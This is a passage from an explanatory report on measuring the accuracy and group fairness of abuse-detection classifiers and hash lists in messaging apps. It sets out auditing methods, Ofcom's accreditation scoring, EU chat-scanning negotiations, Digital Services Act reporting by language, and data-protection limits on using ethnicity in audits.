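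This probability is below one in 1,000 with 10,000 items and a margin of 2 percentage points, or with 40,000 items and a margin of 1 point. They give a similar method for demographic parity.

Those margins are too wide for rare flags. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.2% from one of 0.3% requires a margin of 0.05 percentage points, for which the formula gives about 15 million harmless messages. Like Imana and colleagues' formula, this one overestimates how many messages are needed when events are rare. About 120,000 would be enough.

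The guarantee covers only the kind of data the auditor draws the test set from. If the auditor has to use public posts or donated chats, the certificate applies to those and not necessarily to the messenger.

### What users can check about a hash list

For systems that match pictures against a list of known abuse material, a more basic question is what the list contains. Users can't inspect the list, because making it public would help offenders evade detection. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three ways for the public to check such a system without seeing the list.

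One method lets outside groups certify the list of images with a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough of the groups take part. For instance, five child protection organisations could each hold part of a signing key, and any three could sign together. A phone would reject a list without a valid signature, so neither the provider nor a single organisation under government pressure could add a political picture alone.

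Another method lets the provider prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. A newspaper could ask about a famous photograph of a protest and get an answer that reveals nothing else about the list. But this works only for pictures that somebody thinks to ask about.

The remaining protocol ensures that users whose pictures were wrongly matched receive a notice after a delay, so they can complain about a disclosure they would otherwise never have known about.

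Thomas and colleagues add a way to trace individual entries. Each entry carries the encrypted signature of the organisation that supplied it, and a phone can decrypt the signature only if it has the matching file. A user who thinks the entry is a mistake can show the signature to a judge or a journalist, though this also reveals that the user had the file. Thomas and colleagues compared eight earlier designs and found that none let users verify who had supplied an entry or whether everyone had the same list.

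Someone still has to look at the pictures to confirm that they show abuse. Levy and Robinson noted in 2022 that third parties faced legal barriers to such audits, but thought these barriers would be relatively easy to overcome. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it.

None of these checks gives error rates by group. A list can contain only genuine abuse material and still produce more false matches for one group's photographs than for another's. The list doesn't show how many harmless pictures each group sent or how many of those were falsely matched, so an auditor can't calculate false positive rates from it. Certification also doesn't show how much abuse the system misses, or whether the list covers children of some ethnic groups less well than others.

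The delayed notices could supply part of the missing data if phones counted them. Scheffler and Mayer calculated a rate of 135 false matches a day for WhatsApp. At that rate, a group that sent 1% of the pictures and had an average error rate would get about 490 notices a year. Chance alone would rarely move that total by more than about 45, so a group with twice the average error rate would stand out. Phones would also have to count harmless pictures by group and total each count through secure aggregation. Scheffler and Mayer recommend research into private statistics of this kind to measure fairness and to let the public check a provider's stated false positive rate.

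## What British and European rules ask for

A messaging provider has little reason to publish unflattering error rates for each group unless a law forces it to. Several British and European rules require evidence of a classifier's accuracy, but none of the main ones requires a false positive rate and recall for each ethnic group. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest because it requires the largest platforms to report accuracy by language, but that duty doesn't cover private chats.

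### When a British notice can reach private messages

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a company to use accredited software that detects terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) calls such an order a Technology Notice. A terrorism notice can cover only what users share publicly, but a CSEA notice can also cover private messages. A CSEA notice can instead tell the company to make its best efforts to develop or find suitable software. Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice can't recommend software that analyses private messages.

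Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the company and let it respond. It must also decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate. Ofcom says it must consider factors including freedom of expression, privacy law, journalists' sources and whether a less intrusive measure would work. A notice requiring a company to use accredited software can last up to three years.

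Ofcom must also consider how common the illegal content is on the service. On an encrypted service, nobody can measure this base rate well when violations are rare. The skilled person could combine user reports, metadata and police evidence, but each covers only part of the abuse.

Ofcom has not ruled out accrediting software for encrypted services. The social media company X told Ofcom that scanning for specific content can't work without compromising the encryption, and another respondent wanted it to reject all such software automatically. Ofcom replied that the Act doesn't limit the types of technology it can accredit, and that it will consider encryption when it decides whether to issue a particular notice. It also acknowledged that suitable technology may not exist yet.

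### The minimum standards of accuracy

Ofcom can order a company to use software only if the software is accredited, which requires meeting the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The government published these standards on 4 September, after receiving Ofcom's advice on 8 May. The details below follow the draft in that advice, which the responsible minister could have changed before publication.

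| Principle | Weight | What the developer needs evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 30% | Test results, suitable datasets, reproducible performance, comparison with expert human judgement |
| Fairness | 30% | Work to find and reduce bias, careful data processing, decisions that people can understand |
| Robustness | 30% | Security, reliability over time and across devices, recovery from failures, resistance to attack |
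| Maintainability | 10% | Plans for updates, quality checks, data retention and customer feedback |

The four principles contain 16 objectives, and developers answer questions about each. An assessor gives an answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective or a principle is the percentage of available points that the developer earned. To pass, the software needs:

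- at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics
- at least 40 for every other objective
- at least 60 for each principle
- at least 60 overall, using the weights in the table.

The scores measure the quality of the evidence, so a score of 80 for performance metrics doesn't mean the software catches 80% of abuse. The draft doesn't set a maximum false positive rate, a minimum recall or a limit on the gap between groups.

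Fairness affects whether software passes only through its own minimum score of 60. Its 30% weight makes no difference, because software that scores at least 60 on every principle must also have a weighted average of at least 60.

Ofcom also published sample questions, which it may change. The first question on performance metrics makes the false positive rate mandatory. To earn 5 points, a developer needs independently verified results, broken down by content type, language and scenario where relevant. But this objective has five sample questions, and full marks on four of them give exactly 80, the pass mark. A developer could score 0 on the question about false positives and still pass, unless the assessor treated a missing rate as disqualifying.

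The standards call for "checks for demographic fairness" but don't specify which groups to compare or which measure to use. In the running example, the developer could report that the classifier has equal precision and recall across groups without disclosing that it flags harmless messages from group B twice as often. Ofcom considered a specific standard for accuracy in Welsh but decided it would not be appropriate or proportionate. It plans to ask which languages the software supports. It also accepts results from users outside Britain, whose languages and ethnic backgrounds may differ from those of British users.

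An encrypted service doesn't have to supply this evidence, because developers can use their own test data. The service's own results by group could become relevant later, because Ofcom expects to consider the effects on equality before it issues a notice.

### A scoring example

Suppose a developer applies for accreditation of a classifier that detects new abuse images. Another organisation holds the training data, and the developer has never seen it. Ofcom's sample questions include five on bias, two of them starred because developers in this position may struggle to answer them. This example also includes three questions on data processing, one of them starred, and two on whether people can understand the classifier's decisions. In the invented grades used here, the developer scores 0 on every starred question.

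| Objective | Grades | Score with all questions | Score without starred questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 5, 0*, 5, 1, 0* | 11 of 25 = 44 | 11 of 15 = 73 |
| Data processing | 5, 0*, 1 | 6 of 15 = 40 | 6 of 10 = 60 |
| Understandable decisions | 5, 5 | 10 of 10 = 100 | 10 of 10 = 100 |
| Whole fairness principle | | 27 of 50 = 54 | 27 of 35 = 77 |

If all the questions count, the classifier passes each objective but fails the fairness principle, which requires a score of 60. Scores of 80 for technical performance, 70 for robustness and 60 for maintainability would give it an overall score of 67, but it would still fail.

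The draft lets Ofcom leave out the starred questions if the developer had no access to the classifier's inputs and outputs or its training data. The fairness score then rises to 77 and the classifier passes, although the developer has provided no new evidence.

Ofcom can also leave out a whole objective. If a developer had no evidence on bias or data processing, and Ofcom accepted the reason, the fairness score would depend only on whether people can understand the classifier's decisions. With the same grades for that objective, the score would be 100. A developer with no evidence about bias could therefore score higher on fairness than one with some.

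### Should missing evidence count against the developer?

Leaving these questions out is reasonable because developers generally can't hold child abuse images legally, so some have to rely on the police or another authorised body to handle the data. Scoring them 0 for obeying the law could exclude useful software, and if no software passed, Ofcom couldn't order anyone to use it. Ofcom wanted standards "no higher than is necessary", partly for this reason.

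To get the exemption, a developer has to look for other ways to obtain the evidence, such as asking the data's owner for a summary, and explain why those ways failed. The exemption applies only if Ofcom or its assessor accepts the explanation.

The main objection is that the exemption applies where evidence of bias is scarcest. If nobody has checked whether a classifier recognises the abuse of darker-skinned children, it is no safer for those children just because its developer couldn't look at the pictures. The exemption also covers the objective on comparing the software's decisions with expert human judgement, so a classifier could pass without evidence about bias or about how often experts agree with it.

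An authorised body could run the classifier on its own images, which the developer can't access, and return only the recall for each group. If it couldn't share its labels with the developer's engineers either, it could use a method such as PrivFair. Ofcom could require this test wherever such a body is willing, and otherwise mark the accreditation as "bias not tested". Leaving the questions out of the score without such a label hides the gap from companies that might have to use the software.

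### Why Ofcom didn't require independent tests

In December 2024 Ofcom proposed a possible second stage in which it or another assessor would test any software that had passed the audit. The assessor would have tested all software of the same type on the same dataset, and Ofcom planned to set thresholds for a list of performance measures. In its final advice, Ofcom kept only the audit. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing "for now" because of legal, technical and cost concerns.

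The consultancy PUBLIC estimated the costs in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025):

| Scheme | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants per accreditation period. Testing would add between about £12,000 and £190,000 per applicant in the first year, comparing low estimates with low and high with high. The testers would also need secure computers and legal access to abuse images, which few organisations have. Ofcom worried that the cost and complexity would deter applicants.

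Those obstacles are real, but Ofcom's own reasoning also supports independent tests. Britain's National Crime Agency had suggested that testing all the software on the same real images could build trust. Ofcom decided not to make developers test on specified datasets, partly because it would have no straightforward way to know whether they had done so honestly. A developer could, for instance, alter the images beforehand to improve the results. This is a good argument against the audit's reliance on developers' tests.

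Independent tests could also have provided comparable results by group, since PUBLIC said the test data would have to specify its demographic coverage. Ofcom can still ask for independent compatibility tests when it considers a notice for a particular service. That would be the best time to measure recall and false positives by group, using the version and threshold that would run on users' phones.

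REPHRAIN's earlier evaluation used similar criteria but also included a human rights assessment for a specific use. Ofcom leaves that assessment until it considers issuing a notice.

### Voluntary scanning in the EU

The EU lets companies voluntarily scan private messages for child abuse material, as long as the messages aren't end-to-end encrypted. An earlier permission had lapsed, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted companies to be able to resume scanning. According to Telecompaper's *EU council seeks to reinstate interim measures against online child sexual abuse*, the aim was to protect minors while negotiations on a permanent law continued. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the renewal in July, and the new regulation is valid until 3 April 2028.

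The original 2021 version of this permission required companies to report every year the number and ratio of false positives for each technology they used, what they did to limit errors, and the error rate they achieved. It didn't require companies to break down results by language, ethnicity or any other group. It also didn't specify whether to divide the false positives by all flags or by all harmless messages. In group A of the running example, the first method gives 20% and the second gives 0.2%.

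An encrypted service whose flags are reviewed could supply a false positive rate, but it has nothing to report under this permission because the permission doesn't cover encrypted messages.

### The dispute over a permanent law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have covered encrypted messages. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, negotiators have provisionally excluded them, but in late November 2026 they still disagreed about voluntary scanning of other messages, including whether companies may look for new images and grooming as well as known images. Looking for new images and grooming would involve classifiers, which make far more mistakes than hash matching.

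The other dispute is about whose messages companies may scan. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes it as a choice between allowing companies to scan everyone's messages and requiring them to scan those of suspects. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament insists on targeted scanning with a judge's permission, while the Council and the Commission disagree. There was apparently also talk of bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the three institutions to meet on 8 December.

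Targeting would greatly increase precision. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%. If one message in 100,000 breaks the rule, fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the company scans only suspects, and one in ten of their messages breaks the rule, about 90% of flags are correct.

Requiring judges to approve scanning would also change what a fairness audit needs to count. If judges approved scanning for innocent people in one group twice as often as in another, innocent members of that group would be wrongly flagged twice as often, even if the classifier's false positive rate were the same for both groups. An auditor would need to know how many people in each group the company had scanned, as well as the classifier's error rates.

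Supporters of scanning argue that many victims would otherwise go unnoticed. When EU privacy law began to cover messaging services in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, and the American clearinghouse counted 58% fewer reports from the EU over the following months. The drop suggests that scanning had produced a large share of the reports, but it doesn't show how many were correct or led the police to a child.

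More than 500 scientists and researchers opposed mandatory scanning in an open letter in September 2025. They argued that detectors produce too many false positives and false negatives to use on hundreds of millions of people, and that scanning on phones undermines E2EE whatever the method. Excluding encrypted messages meets the second objection for now. If companies may use classifiers on everyone's unencrypted messages, the first objection still applies, as does Wilde's argument that nobody can properly validate a detector for new images.

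Neither side's case depends on error rates by group. Without those rates, lawmakers can't tell which groups would face most of the wrong suspicions or whose abuse the classifier would miss, though the rates wouldn't settle whether mass scanning is proportionate.

### Accuracy by language under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content. In its response to Ofcom's consultation, Google pointed to two provisions on automated moderation. Article 15(1)(e) requires companies to report indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. Article 42(2)(c) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these figures down by the official languages of the member states.

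The Act doesn't define "accuracy" or "rate of error". If groups A and B in the running example wrote in two different languages, a company could report any of these figures as its error rate:

| What the company counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions, as a share of all messages | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of harmless messages | 0.2% | 0.4% |
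| Missed violations, as a share of all violations | 20% | 20% |
| Flags reversed on appeal, as a share of all flags | 8% | 4% |

(The last row assumes that 40% of wrongly flagged senders in group A appeal and win, and 20% in group B.)

Depending on the measure chosen, the classifier looks worse for group B, equally good for both groups or better for group B. Overall accuracy is especially uninformative when violations are rare. This classifier makes the right decision on 99.6% of group A's messages, but one that flagged nothing would still be right on 99% of them. Useful reports would give all four cells of the confusion matrix for each language, along with how many messages reviewers had labelled and how the company chose them.

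Even with clear definitions, a breakdown by language would hide some groups. Arabic is not an official language of any member state, so a company could leave it out. A minority that writes a dialect of German would be counted in the German total.

An encrypted service could use secure aggregation to supply flag rates by language. If it had reviewed flags, it could also supply precision and false positive rates this way, but recall would be much harder.

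The law doesn't require private messengers to measure the fairness of their classifiers. The general duty to report on automated moderation can apply to them, but the duty to report by language applies only to very large online platforms and search engines. Private chats with recipients the sender has chosen don't count as an online platform, though a messenger's public channels can. Fairness figures may also be useful to companies in Britain, because Ofcom is willing to accept them as evidence for accreditation.

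### Using sensitive traits to test for bias

To compare ethnic or religious groups, an auditor needs data that the law protects strictly. Under Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may not process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Article 9 does not list language, age or sex. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the restriction also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, so estimating ethnicity from a surname and address would probably need an exception too.

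Explicit consent is one exception to the general ban on processing data about people's ethnicity. It suits an audit in which users enter their ethnicity and the app keeps the answer on their phone. Users must be free to refuse consent or withdraw it later.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a specific permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. As enacted, it covers only developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, a category that doesn't include ordinary content moderation. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, so a messaging provider would need to check whether the extension was in force before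 relying on it.

British law is more favourable to this kind of audit. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation without consent when they need it to check whether groups are treated equally. They can't use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and anyone can tell them in writing to stop processing their data. An audit that produces only totals fits these conditions well. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also told Ofcom that strong accuracy standards should help companies meet their data protection duties on fairness and accuracy.

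Neither of these permissions requires a messenger to publish error rates by ethnicity. An encrypted service could calculate flag rates by ethnicity from users' own answers about their ethnicity, and false positive rates if it also had the results of flag reviews. But users' phones would have to read and send information stored on them. The EU's ePrivacy rules generally require consent for that unless it is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for, and a fairness audit probably isn't strictly necessary. The service would still need consent if it used secure aggregation, though people may be more willing to give it.
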